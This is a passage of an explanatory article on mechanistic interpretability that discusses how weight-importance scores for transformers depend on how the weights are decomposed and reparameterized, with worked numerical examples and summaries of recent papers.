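# Choosing interpretability metrics that do not depend on how weights are decomposed

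## What it means to score a part of a network's weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying its internals. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out its weights, but they are hard to understand. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares them to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which a person can barely follow even though a machine can run them.

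One common way to study a network is to score pieces of its weights. A score might measure how much a piece matters to the network's answers, or whether the answers would improve without it. The analyst decides how to divide the weights into pieces, and many scores, including some very natural ones, change with that decision.

### The machinery

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every possible next token.

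A network's weights are stored in matrices. A weight matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. The entry in row i and column j determines how much increasing input j raises output i, if the entry is positive, or lowers it, if the entry is negative. A layer is one stage of processing, built from a few such matrices. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. In an MLP layer, one matrix computes the inputs to a set of units called neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a single number, and another matrix turns the results into the layer's output.

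The layers communicate through the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a running sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its result. Because the sum is linear, one could rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behavior, so no single coordinate of the stream is special.

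An attention layer contains several heads, which each add their results to the stream independently. Each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much the current position draws on each earlier position. The value matrix extracts the information to carry over, and the output matrix writes it into the stream at the current position.

The loss measures how badly the network predicts. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P, as the sum of P log(P/Q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two are identical, and it doesn't measure which is closer to the truth. Both quantities are measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which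 the loss would change if the weight moved slightly.

Ablation is a cruder method in which the analyst sets a part to zero, runs the network again on the same text and compares the results. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, do this one weight at a time. They use the KL divergence between the two runs at each position to find where in the text the weight matters, and the change in average loss to measure its overall importance. Across their four models, the loss changes ranged from above 10⁻³ to below 10⁻⁶, where they can no longer tell an effect from noise.

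### Why anyone wants a score

A network has too many weights to read them all. Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest and ignored the many small ones, though they admitted that they did not know how much they were missing. Researchers hope that scoring will let them choose what to read in a more principled way, by ranking the parts and discarding those that do nothing.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, carried out the plan on a one-layer transformer. They rewrote it as a set of direct connections between units a person might understand, such as tokens and learned features. They then estimated each connection's effectiveness, the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than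 0.1. Pruning by raw size raised the loss far more.

The surviving 15% of connections still number about 50 million, because the rewritten model has about 331 million parameters, compared with 2.9 million in the original. Turner and colleagues doubt that a sharper score would help much, and think that choosing a different set of units to connect would help more. If they are right, the choice of units limits what a score can achieve more than its formula does.

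### Ways to divide the same weights

A part is any piece of the weights that has its own score. A decomposition is a set of parts that add up to the original weights. The parts may overlap. If every entry belongs to exactly one part, the decomposition is a partition.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat decomposing a network as the first step of reverse engineering, followed by describing the parts and testing the descriptions. They also argue that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe a network's parameters as a single vector with no obvious division into parts.

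Bushnaq and colleagues' test network illustrates how much the choice matters. It has four layers, each with six heads and 3,072 neurons, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Its weights fill 24 matrices, not counting those that translate tokens into vectors and back. Every count below follows from these dimensions except the number of learned parts, which comes from their decomposition.

| Kind of part | Number in this network |
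|---|---|
| Attention heads (attention weights only) | 24 |
| Tiles of 64 by 64 entries | 6,912 |
| Neurons (MLP weights only) | 12,288 |
| Singular directions | 18,432 at most |
| Learned rank-one parts | 38,912, about 10,000 of them in use |
| Single entries | 28,311,552 |
| Virtual weights between neurons of different layers | 56,623,104 |

Single entries are the finest partition of the weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested how often an entry has a short description of when it matters that also holds on new text. In two transformers trained so that most weights are exactly zero, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had such a description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary dense models. Entries may therefore be sensible parts for a sparse network, but they look like poor ones for the dense networks people use.

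A tile is a rectangular block of entries in a weight matrix. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) cut the matrices of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, into vertical strips, typically 512 columns wide, and analyzed each strip separately. Tiles are easy to make, but their borders depend on the order in which the columns happen to be stored.

The network's architecture defines its neurons and heads. Each neuron has one row of the matrix leading into it and one column of the matrix leading out, and each head has its blocks of the four attention matrices. Sharkey and colleagues document the standard complaint about both, which is that one neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things.

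Singular directions come from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. Each term is a rank-one part that reads one input direction, v, and writes one output direction, u, with strength σ. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The terms generally don't partition the matrix's entries, since a single term can contribute to every entry. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies SVD to MLP matrices. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, apply it to attention heads too. They report that heads credited with one job in earlier work, such as supplying the right person's name at the end of a sentence, contain several overlapping subfunctions along different singular directions.

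A matrix has only as many singular directions as its rank, here at most 768. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the features cannot all be perpendicular. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore allow more rank-one parts than the matrix has rank, and do not require them to be perpendicular. Their 24 matrices have a combined rank of at most 18,432. They started with more than twice that many parts, but only about a quarter of the parts were still in use after training. A part can also span several attention heads. In the attention layer they examined most closely, most query and key parts had some weight in every head.

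Infinitely many sums of rank-one parts give the same matrix, and, as *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out, the weights alone do not determine which sum matches the mechanisms the model uses. Choosing a sum therefore requires something beyond the weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues use an optimization.

Virtual weights are direct connections between units that may be many layers apart. They are the product of the matrix one layer uses to write to the residual stream and the matrix a later layer uses to read from it. Voss and colleagues, who call these expanded weights, warn that they can mislead when there are nonlinear steps in between. In the image network they studied, some units detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture excites such a unit through one intermediate detector and inhibits it through another, so the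 two contributions cancel in the product even though the influence is strong. Virtual weights also fail the definition of a decomposition because they do not add up to the original weights, and Turner and colleagues note that deleting one corresponds to no edit of the original matrices.

### Two small examples

Suppose tile A holds the single entry 3, and tile B holds the entries 2 and 2. If we score each tile by summed magnitude, the total of its entries with the signs dropped, B gets 4 and A gets 3, so B ranks first. If we then split B into two tiles of one entry each, those tiles get 2 each and A still gets 3, so A ranks first.

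The network's weights are the same in both rankings. But an analyst who prunes everything except the top-ranked part will keep the two 2s under the original tiling and the 3 after the split.

In the other example, the number of parts depends on how the matrix is divided. The 2 by 2 matrix whose entries are all 2 maps inputs x₁ and x₂ to 2(x₁ + x₂) at both outputs. Dividing it by entry gives four equal parts, and dividing it by row gives two, one for each output. The SVD gives only one part, because the matrix has rank one and a single term with strength 4 reproduces it exactly.

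Each description is correct. But suppose the analyst measures a part's size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and discards every part smaller than 3. The single entries have size 2 and all of them go. The rows have size √8, about 2.83, and they go as well. The singular direction has size 4 and stays, and with it the entire matrix. (Single entries and single rows are rank-one parts too, so the four-way division is already a case of more rank-one parts than the matrix has rank.)

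### Two senses of "direction"

Researchers use the word "direction" for two things that a score might try to capture.

Effectiveness does not show whether a part helps or harms the network, because a KL divergence does not distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used a score that does. To separate useful connections from side effects of superposition, they scored each connection in a toy network by how the loss changed when they ablated it. Turner and colleagues call this quantity helpfulness. It is positive if the loss rises when the connection is removed and negative if the loss falls.

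A weight's helpfulness is different from its sign, which only determines whether one unit excites or inhibits another. Inhibition can be useful. For example, one feature in the model of Turner and colleagues responds mainly to line breaks, and some of its most helpful incoming connections are strongly negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which keep it from firing in the wrong places.

The other sense is geometric. If all of a network's weights are written as one long vector, any change to them is also a vector, with a direction in weight space. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes how to find a useful direction by briefly training one copy of a model toward a behavior and another toward its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Adding this direction to a model's weights, or removing it, shifts the behavior. One application is reducing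 sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

A part of a matrix is also a direction in weight space once it is padded with zeros for the rest of the network. Ablating the part means subtracting it from the weights, which moves them backward along that direction by the part's full length. A singular direction is strictly a pair of directions, one in the layer's input space and one in its output space, but the pair defines a rank-one matrix, which is also a direction in weight space.

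### Three ways for a score to change

A score for part of a network can change when the weights change but the function they compute does not. Doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves every prediction the same, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that such rescalings can reorder the heads in a ranking by gradient size.

A score, or a conclusion drawn from it, has decomposition invariance if it stays the same when the analyst divides the same weights into different parts. The ranking in the tile example lacks this property, because A and B changed places when the division changed. That ranking used summed magnitude, which is additive, meaning that two parts joined together score the sum of their separate scores. Additivity is therefore not enough to make a ranking invariant.

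A score can avoid one of these problems and still have the other. For example, ablating a whole head and measuring the loss gives the same result before and after the queries and keys are rescaled. But the score still depends on choosing the head as the part, and it doesn't determine what half a head would score.

The last choice is how far downstream to measure the effect. A local score covers only a part and what lies next to it, while an end-to-end score measures the effect on the network's output or loss. Manvi and Tajreen found that local scores can be badly misleading. One of their scores measures how much of a tile's own output lies along the tile's main direction, compared with a random direction. A tile one column wide can write in only one direction, so it scores about 0.999 whatever the network does with it. When they compared against the output of the whole matrix instead, single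 columns in the first layer's outgoing MLP matrix scored 0.006, and directions from the wide tiles scored 0.126.

Even that comparison covers only the matrix itself. Turner and colleagues also examined the model's predictions and found that the largest direct connection from the token "IN" favored "utions" as the next token, a continuation that never occurs in the training text. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth of that of the most effective connections from the same token, and the little effect it had made the predictions worse.

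## When the same function can be written with different weights

A reparameterization changes a network's weights from θ to T(θ) without changing its output, so f(x; T(θ)) = f(x; θ) for every input x. One example is doubling an attention head's query matrix and halving its key matrix.

A score that describes what the network has learned to compute must be the same for θ and T(θ). If T only reorders the parts, for example by swapping two neurons, each part's score should move with it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) apply the same requirement to claims about a network's internal vectors in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that if a claim is true of one set of weights but false of another that computes the same function, the claim describes the weights, not the function.

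In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) use "reparametrization" differently, to mean a change of variables, such as storing the logarithm of a variance instead of the variance. They call changes like the doubling and halving above "symmetries".

### Which changes leave the function alone

Many networks use the ReLU nonlinearity, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If s is positive, ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant term in its input) by s therefore multiplies its activation by s. Dividing its outgoing weights by s cancels this, so the network's output stays the same. Each neuron can have its own s.

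Newer language models often use SwiGLU layers, in which each unit multiplies two numbers, one that has passed through a nonlinearity and one that has not. Multiplying the weights that produce the second number by a nonzero constant c and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by c leaves the layer's function unchanged. The same rescaling changes the function if it is applied to the weights that produce the first number.

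Let Q, K, V and O be the query, key, value and output matrices of an attention head, and let xᵢ be the input vector at position i. How much position i attends to position j depends on (Qxᵢ)ᵀ(Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀQᵀKxⱼ. Q and K affect this score only through the product QᵀK, so multiplying Q by c and K by 1/c does not change the head's output. The same is true of V and O, because the head's output is OV times an attention-weighted sum of the input vectors.

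A low-rank matrix can be written as a product in many ways. Suppose the matrix is BA, where A turns the input into r numbers and B turns those r numbers into the output. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model efficiently by training a correction of this form and leaving the original matrix unchanged. For any invertible r by r matrix G, the pair BG and G⁻¹A has the same product as B and A, because G and G⁻¹ cancel in the middle. A diagonal G only shifts scale between the two factors of each of the r rank-one parts that sum to BA, and reordering the columns of a diagonal G also reorders those parts. Any other invertible G mixes them into different rank-one parts with the same sum.

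Kim points out that common compression methods make these changes on purpose, rescaling adjacent matrices so that the numbers are easier to store at low precision. Any gradient-based pruning done afterward then uses whatever scales the compression step left.

### How the gradients rescale

Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, has output b·a·x, and the loss is the output itself. With a = 2, b = 3 and x = 1, the loss is 6. Its gradient with respect to a is b, which is 3, and its gradient with respect to b is a, which is 2.

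Multiplying b by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves the output at 6, but the gradient with respect to a rises to 30 and the gradient with respect to b falls to 0.2. The weight that shrank tenfold now has a gradient ten times as large, because adding 0.01 to a weight of 0.2 is a much bigger relative change than adding it to a weight of 2.

The matrix version follows from the chain rule. Let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product M = BA. The gradient with respect to A is BᵀZ, and the gradient with respect to B is ZAᵀ. Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves M and Z unchanged, so the gradient for A becomes GᵀBᵀZ and the gradient for B becomes ZAᵀ(G⁻¹)ᵀ. If G is c times the identity, the gradient for A is multiplied by c and the gradient for B is divided by c.

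A common score for a pair of matrices is the length of their combined gradient. Write α for the squared length of the gradient for A, and β for that of B. The score after rescaling is then

S(c) = √(αc² + β/c²).

The score has a minimum of √(2√(αβ)), at c² = √(β/α), and no maximum. In the two-weight network, α is 9 and β is 4, so the score starts at √13, or about 3.61. Changing c can lower it to about 3.46 or raise it without limit.

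### Any ranking of the heads

Kim's Theorem 1 applies this to a ranking. If each head has its own scale c, and both gradients in every pair are nonzero, then choosing the scales can produce any ranking of the heads by raw gradient length without changing the function.

Changing a head's scaling factor c can give its score any value from its minimum upward, and we can choose c independently for each head. We can therefore rank the heads in any order by giving them distinct scores above the largest minimum. This means any set of k heads can be the top k, or the bottom k.

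Kim applied the construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and exactly reversed the ranking of the layer's 12 heads using scales between 0.159 and 4.53. No prediction changed, and the outputs moved by less than 10⁻⁵, which is rounding error.

In some models, several query heads share one key matrix. These heads must also share a scale, so the theorem applies to groups of heads in these models.

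The theorem applies to the length of the raw weight gradient and to scores that inherit its dependence on scale, but it doesn't apply to many other gradient-based scores. Taylor scores multiply each weight by its gradient, so the two factors of c cancel. The same cancellation occurs in another common head score, the derivative of the loss with respect to a mask that multiplies the head's output. Gradients with respect to the network's input stay the same under every reparameterization, because they depend only on the function.

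### Testing real rankings

A theorem about what is possible doesn't show how far ordinary rankings move. Kim measured this with an audit that anyone can repeat on another score:

1. Copy a trained model and apply an exact reparameterization to the copy.
2. Run both versions on the same data and compare their outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, stop, because the transformation is faulty and the audit is invalid.
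3. Compute the score in both versions. Compare the rankings, the top k and the average size of the scores.
4. Compare the decisions that follow, such as which heads to prune, and the accuracy of the pruned models.
5. Repeat the comparison with a score that should be immune.

The main series has 66 audits on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. Each audit rescales either the query and key matrices or the value and output matrices of the 12 heads in one layer of a text classifier, using scales from 0.125 to 10. In the median audit, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients before rescaling was still in the top three afterward. In some audits, none of them were.

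Two sets of three heads drawn at random from 12 also have a median overlap of 1/3. In a larger series of tests on DistilBERT with several random samples of the data, the mean overlap was 0.51 for this range of scales, compared with 0.25 for random draws. For scales between 0.5 and 2, it was 0.79. Across the other classifiers Kim tested at this milder range, the mean overlap was between 0.56 and 0.74.

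Rescaling can change which examples exceed a fixed threshold even when it barely changes their ranking. Private training methods shrink any single example's gradient if it exceeds a set length, to limit that example's influence. In the 66 audits, the rescaling moved a median of 20.8% of examples across this threshold. In a separate series on DistilBERT, the order of the examples hardly changed.

The largest difference appeared in ELECTRA, another text classifier, on a task of telling positive from negative sentences. Kim ranked all 144 heads by raw gradient, before and after rescaling queries and keys, and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads in each case. Eighteen heads were the same in both sets. The model pruned using the weights as trained scored 50.92%, about what guessing gives, while the one pruned using the rescaled weights scored 94.84%, close to the full model's 95.18%. The first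 model had no heads left in the last layer, and the second had two.

This was the largest gap in 14 such comparisons, and it came from the widest range of scales. A narrower range can also produce a large gap, depending on the task. With scales between 0.5 and 2, pruning the lowest heads of the classifier RoBERTa gave a gap of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task, but less than half a point on the sentiment task.

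Trained models are much better balanced than the cases in these tests. In eight public checkpoints (saved copies of trained models), Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to make each head's paired matrices equal in size. By the formula for S(c), factors that close to 1 change a head's score by at most about 20%, so only heads with fairly similar scores can swap ranks. Raw gradient rankings of an untouched checkpoint are therefore less arbitrary than the theorem might suggest. The risk of an arbitrary ranking is greater after a compression step, or when someone compares models whose scales were set in different ways.

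Scores without gradients can fail in the same way. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, examined a pruning method that removes the hidden units whose activations vary least. Multiplying a ReLU unit's activation by s and dividing its outgoing weights by s leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the unit's variance by s². Multiplying the variance by the squared length of the outgoing weights corrects for this, because that squared length is divided by s². Asiaee rescaled units of an image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100, and used each score to select half of them to keep before and after rescaling. With plain variance, the overlap between the two sets (shared units divided by all units in either set) was 0.35, compared with about 0.33 by chance. With the corrected score, the two sets were identical every time.

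In the network as trained, though, the two scores did about equally well. Asiaee kept half the units and swapped internal activations between inputs in both the original and pruned networks. The two networks predicted the same class 67.5% of the time with the corrected score and 66.6% with plain variance.

### Scores that survive

Kim tests several replacements for the raw gradient. The two-weight network shows how each behaves when b grows tenfold and a shrinks tenfold.

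| Score | At a = 2, b = 3 | At a = 0.2, b = 30 | Survives mixing by any G? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient length | 3.61 | 30.0 | No |
| Ablation in function space | 6 | 6 | Yes, for the whole product |
| Path-normalized gradient | 8.49 | 8.49 | No |
| Gradient length after balancing | 3.46 | 3.46 | No |
| Quotient-space score | 1 | 1 | Yes, for the whole product |

Ablation in function space removes a head's output and measures how much the network's own outputs change, as a root mean square over the data. It doesn't refer to the weights' scale at all, so it survives every reparameterization that leaves the head the same head. The cost is one extra run of the network per head. It doesn't help with the r separate coordinates inside a product BA, because mixing by G changes what "coordinate 3" refers to. (Kim also proves that deleting one such coordinate can change the product by an arbitrarily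 large amount, depending on G.)

The path-normalized score multiplies the length of each block of weights by the length of its gradient, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared products. It needs only gradients that have already been computed. In the small network, 2 × 3 becomes 0.2 × 30 and 3 × 2 becomes 30 × 0.2, so both products remain 6. The same cancellation occurs for any rescaling of whole blocks, such as multiplying queries by c and keys by 1/c. Mixing, however, changes the lengths of the blocks and their gradients in ways that don't generally cancel.

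Canonical balancing rescales the weights before computing the score, so existing methods can run on the balanced model without modification. It multiplies B by c and divides A by c, where c = √(‖A‖/‖B‖) and ‖·‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Both matrices then have the same norm, and every rescaled version of the pair becomes the same balanced pair. In the small network, both weights become √6. Like the path-normalized score, canonical balancing handles scaling but not mixing.

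In all 66 audits, these methods picked the same top three heads before and after rescaling.

The quotient-space score handles mixing by treating all pairs B and A with the same product as a single object, the product M, and measuring the gradient Z there. Let P be the projection onto the directions that B can write, and R the projection onto the directions that A reads. The score is the length of PZ + ZR − PZR, the part of Z that small changes to A and B can act on. Replacing B by BG doesn't change which directions it can write, replacing A by G⁻¹A doesn't change which directions it reads, and Z depends only on M. So the score is the same for every invertible G, provided that A and B have full rank r. Kim gives a formula that computes it from the gradients for A and B, without building Z. The score can't show which of the r coordinates matters, because G mixes them.

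Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a score that gave every head a 5 would pass all of them. Balancing made the two ELECTRA rankings identical, but Kim warns that the heads they agree on may still be a bad choice to prune.

### What is fixed in an attention head

Reparameterizing a head leaves the products QᵀK and OV unchanged. Elhage and colleagues used these products to describe what a head attends to and what it copies. If G is any invertible matrix, replacing Q by GQ and K by (G⁻¹)ᵀK leaves QᵀK the same. Conversely, any two full-rank pairs with the same product are related by exactly one such G. A score on full-rank Q and K that stays the same for every G therefore depends only on QᵀK.

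Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which many language models use to encode word order, leave fewer ways to change the query and key weights without changing the function. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. The attention between two tokens at distance τ then depends on QᵀR(τ)K, where R(τ) is the combined rotation, so there is a separate product for each distance instead of one fixed product.

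With RoPE, a change of query and key coordinates preserves the attention scores at every relative position only if it commutes with every rotation R(τ). When each pair of coordinates rotates at a different speed, the only changes that meet this condition rotate and scale each pair separately. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64. RoPE doesn't affect the value and output matrices, so they still allow any invertible change of coordinates.

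Kim's checklist states that, in models with RoPE, an overall scaling of queries against keys is the only change to their weights that leaves attention scores unchanged. Yao and colleagues derive a larger set of such changes, as does Bento (2026) in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*. The larger set is correct because scaling a plane evenly, or rotating it, commutes with the rotation RoPE applies to that plane. Kim's audits of RoPE models are still valid, but they cover only one of the available directions.

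Bento uses the invariant products to compute a score, ρ, for each head without running the model. The score measures how much QᵀR(τ)K differs from QᵀK, relative to the size of QᵀK, averaged over distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A head with ρ = 0 can't use relative position at those distances, whatever the input. Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head acts as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74. Induction heads match content, so it makes sense that they depend little on position. But ρ describes what a head can do, and many heads with a low ρ are not induction heads.

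Even QᵀK can change while the model computes the same function. Adding the same amount to all of one token's attention scores has no effect on its attention, as Bento notes, but it can change ρ. Many transformers also have a normalization step just before the head that multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Doubling a gain and halving the matching column of every matrix applied to the step's output leaves the model's function unchanged, but it changes the entries of QᵀK and can change any score based on their size.

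The same issue affects comparisons between heads. Elhage and colleagues' Composition Score estimates how much a later head uses an earlier head's output. It multiplies one invariant product from each head and divides the size of the result by the sizes of those two products. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out that inserting a matrix and its inverse between the two products leaves the combined product the same but changes the sizes in the denominator, and therefore the score. They also found that routine preprocessing of the weights changed the score substantially.

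The alternative measure ignores the size of the weights and compares only the directions one head writes with those another reads. It adds up the squared cosines of the angles between those two sets of directions, which gives 0 for no overlap and 64 for complete overlap in GPT-2 small. Mixing inside a head does not change it. Over all pairs of heads, the two measures mostly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among the pairs in the top 3% by either measure, which an analyst would look at first, the correlation was between −0.25 and 0.19. The new measure's strongest links more often joined heads that earlier work had placed in the same circuit. It still depends on angles in the residual stream, so stretching the stream's coordinates through the normalization gains would change it.

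### Cosine similarity under a change of basis

Researchers often compare internal vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Rotations preserve angles, but a general invertible matrix doesn't.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the last hidden vector h of small image classifiers by an invertible matrix D and replaced the output matrix W with WD⁻¹. Since WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, the predictions stayed the same. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the cosine similarity of two inputs changed by 0.13 on average, and roughly eight of each input's ten nearest neighbors remained among its ten nearest. In a network trained on small photographs, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbor of 37% of the inputs.

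If h comes out of a ReLU layer, generally no choice of earlier weights will produce Dh. The transformed model is the old network with an extra matrix inside it, not another setting of the same weights. Cain's results show that the output layer gives the same outputs for both versions, but not that training could have produced either one.

Keys inside an attention head are a clearer example, because the architecture does allow their coordinates to change without changing the function the model computes. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory during text generation by discarding some of the stored keys based on their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. To avoid this, Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between keys k₁ and k₂ by averaging the square of qᵀ(k₁ − k₂) over the queries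 q that actually occur. This is the mean squared change in attention score from swapping one key for the other. Any change of coordinates that preserves the attention scores also preserves this distance. If the queries point equally in all directions, it reduces to the ordinary distance between keys.

Another option is to choose coordinates by a fixed rule. Cain proposes whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. This makes results comparable, as balancing does for paired matrices, but they still depend on the choice of rule.

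### When the coordinates carry information

Training produces a particular set of weights, and their coordinates are not always arbitrary. A basis is privileged when something singles out its axes, and a few things in a neural network do this.

Nonlinearities that act on each number separately are the clearest case of privileged axes. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The only linear changes of coordinates that commute with ReLU are reordering and positive scaling, and under both, each neuron still corresponds to a single neuron. It is therefore legitimate to treat a neuron as a part and report the effect of ablating it. The size of its weights or activations is still arbitrary because each neuron can be rescaled, and a privileged axis may not mean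 anything to a person.

RoPE does something similar inside queries and keys. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, which makes the pair a well-defined unit but leaves the choice of axes within it arbitrary.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also favor certain coordinates. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the squared length of a part's gradient is the rate at which updating that part lowers the loss. A raw gradient score is therefore a sensible measure of which parts would learn fastest from the current weights, but it is a mistake to present it as a measure of each part's importance to the function.

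Kristiadi and colleagues say the missing ingredient is the metric, the rule for measuring how long a step in weight space is. They show that gradient descent, in the limit of small steps, follows the same path after a change of variables if one converts the metric along with everything else. The inconsistency arises because people usually keep using ordinary length after the change.

Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. Rotating the residual stream replaces the weights that read from or write to it with combinations of the old ones, so Adam's path from the rotated starting point would not be a rotated copy of its original path. Adam could therefore give the stream's axes a meaning that the architecture doesn't. Whether it has done so needs to be checked in each model.

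Two models that compute the same function can start to differ after a single step of further training. Kim tested this with one step of AdamW, a variant of Adam, on a pair of value and output matrices in RoBERTa. After rescaling the pair, Kim also converted the optimizer's stored averages to the new scales, accurate to about one part in two million. The step changed the product OV by 3.5 times as much as it did without rescaling, and the cosine between the two changes was 0.68.

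Training also helps explain why public checkpoints are so well balanced. Kim cites a result that gradient descent with very small steps conserves the difference between the squared sizes of two paired matrices, so a pair that starts small and balanced stays close to balance. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, also pushes pairs toward balance. Among all rescalings of a pair, the penalty is smallest at c = √(‖A‖/‖B‖). Canonical balancing picks the same scale, so it is a less arbitrary convention than it may seem.

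Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, but they ask anyone who claims more to show that the same geometry appears across random seeds and training runs. Kim gives a more practical rule. If a decision changes only under extreme rescaling, an analyst can keep the score but should state the convention that fixes the scales. If it changes even for scales between 0.5 and 2, the analyst should balance the weights first or use a different score.

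## What happens to a score when parts are split, merged or redrawn

The remedies for reparameterization apply to a list of parts that has already been chosen. Balancing a model's query and key matrices lets an analyst rank twelve heads consistently, but it doesn't show whether heads are the right parts to rank. In this section, the weights stay fixed and only their division into parts changes.

An additive score S satisfies S(p + q) = S(p) + S(q) for any two parts p and q. Many common scores are not additive, even in a network with one weight.

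### Splitting a single weight

Let the weight be w = 2, and let f(w) = w² be some quantity measured at the network's output. With the weight in place f is 4, and without it f is 0. The analyst can treat the weight as one part of size 2, two halves of size 1, or four quarters of size 0.5. (Splitting a single number may look artificial, but the SVD does the same thing to a matrix's entries.)

The ablation effect of a part p is f(w) − f(w − p). When f(w) = w² and w = 2, removing the whole weight lowers f by 4. Removing one half leaves a weight of 1 and lowers f from 4 to 1, so each half scores 3 and the two total 6. Removing one quarter leaves a weight of 1.5 and lowers f from 4 to 2.25, so each quarter scores 1.75 and the four total 7.

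A second-order score is half the second derivative of f times the square of the part's size. Here that is p², so the scores add up to 4 for the whole weight, 2 for the halves and 1 for the quarters.

The Taylor score multiplies each part p by the gradient at w, which is 4. It is additive, but its total of 8 is twice the true effect, because the gradient gets smaller as the weight shrinks. Averaging the gradient along the path from zero to w corrects this. At αw the gradient is 4α, which averages 2 for α between 0 and 1. Each part then scores 2p, and the total is 4 however w is split.

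| Total score of all parts | Whole | Halves | Quarters | Ever finer pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 4 | 6 | 7 | approaches 8 |
| Second-order score | 4 | 2 | 1 | approaches 0 |
| Part times gradient at w | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Part times average gradient from 0 to w | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The ablation total approaches the Taylor total because removing a very small piece barely changes the weight, so the gradient at w predicts the effect almost exactly.

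Second-order scores are meant for trained networks, where the gradient is close to zero, and w² has a gradient of 4 at w = 2. The same numbers appear in the proper setting, though. If the loss is (w − 2)², training has reached the minimum, and removing a part of size p raises the loss by exactly p². The second-order score is now also the true ablation effect. (Scores based on a KL divergence behave in the same way for small parts, since the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed.)

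Suppose the analyst discards every part that scores below 0.3. The analyst keeps the weight if it is left whole or split into halves. If it is split into quarters, each scores 0.25, so the analyst discards all four and the loss rises by 4. If it is split into 100 pieces, each scores 0.0004, and the scores add up to 0.04, a hundredth of the increase in loss from removing all the pieces.

This rule still fails with an additive score, because 100 pieces with path-averaged scores of 0.04 each would also fall below the threshold. An additive score does allow a better rule, which is to limit the total score of everything removed. But that total matches the actual effect of removal exactly only when every part is removed. Each half has a path-averaged score of 2, but removing just one half lowers w² by 3 and raises (w − 2)² by 1.

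### Cross terms

The missing amounts come from interactions between parts. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, so its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j moves. If g is the gradient and f is quadratic, removing part p lowers f by gᵀp − ½pᵀHp. For two parts together, the quadratic piece is

½(p + q)ᵀH(p + q) = ½pᵀHp + ½qᵀHq + pᵀHq.

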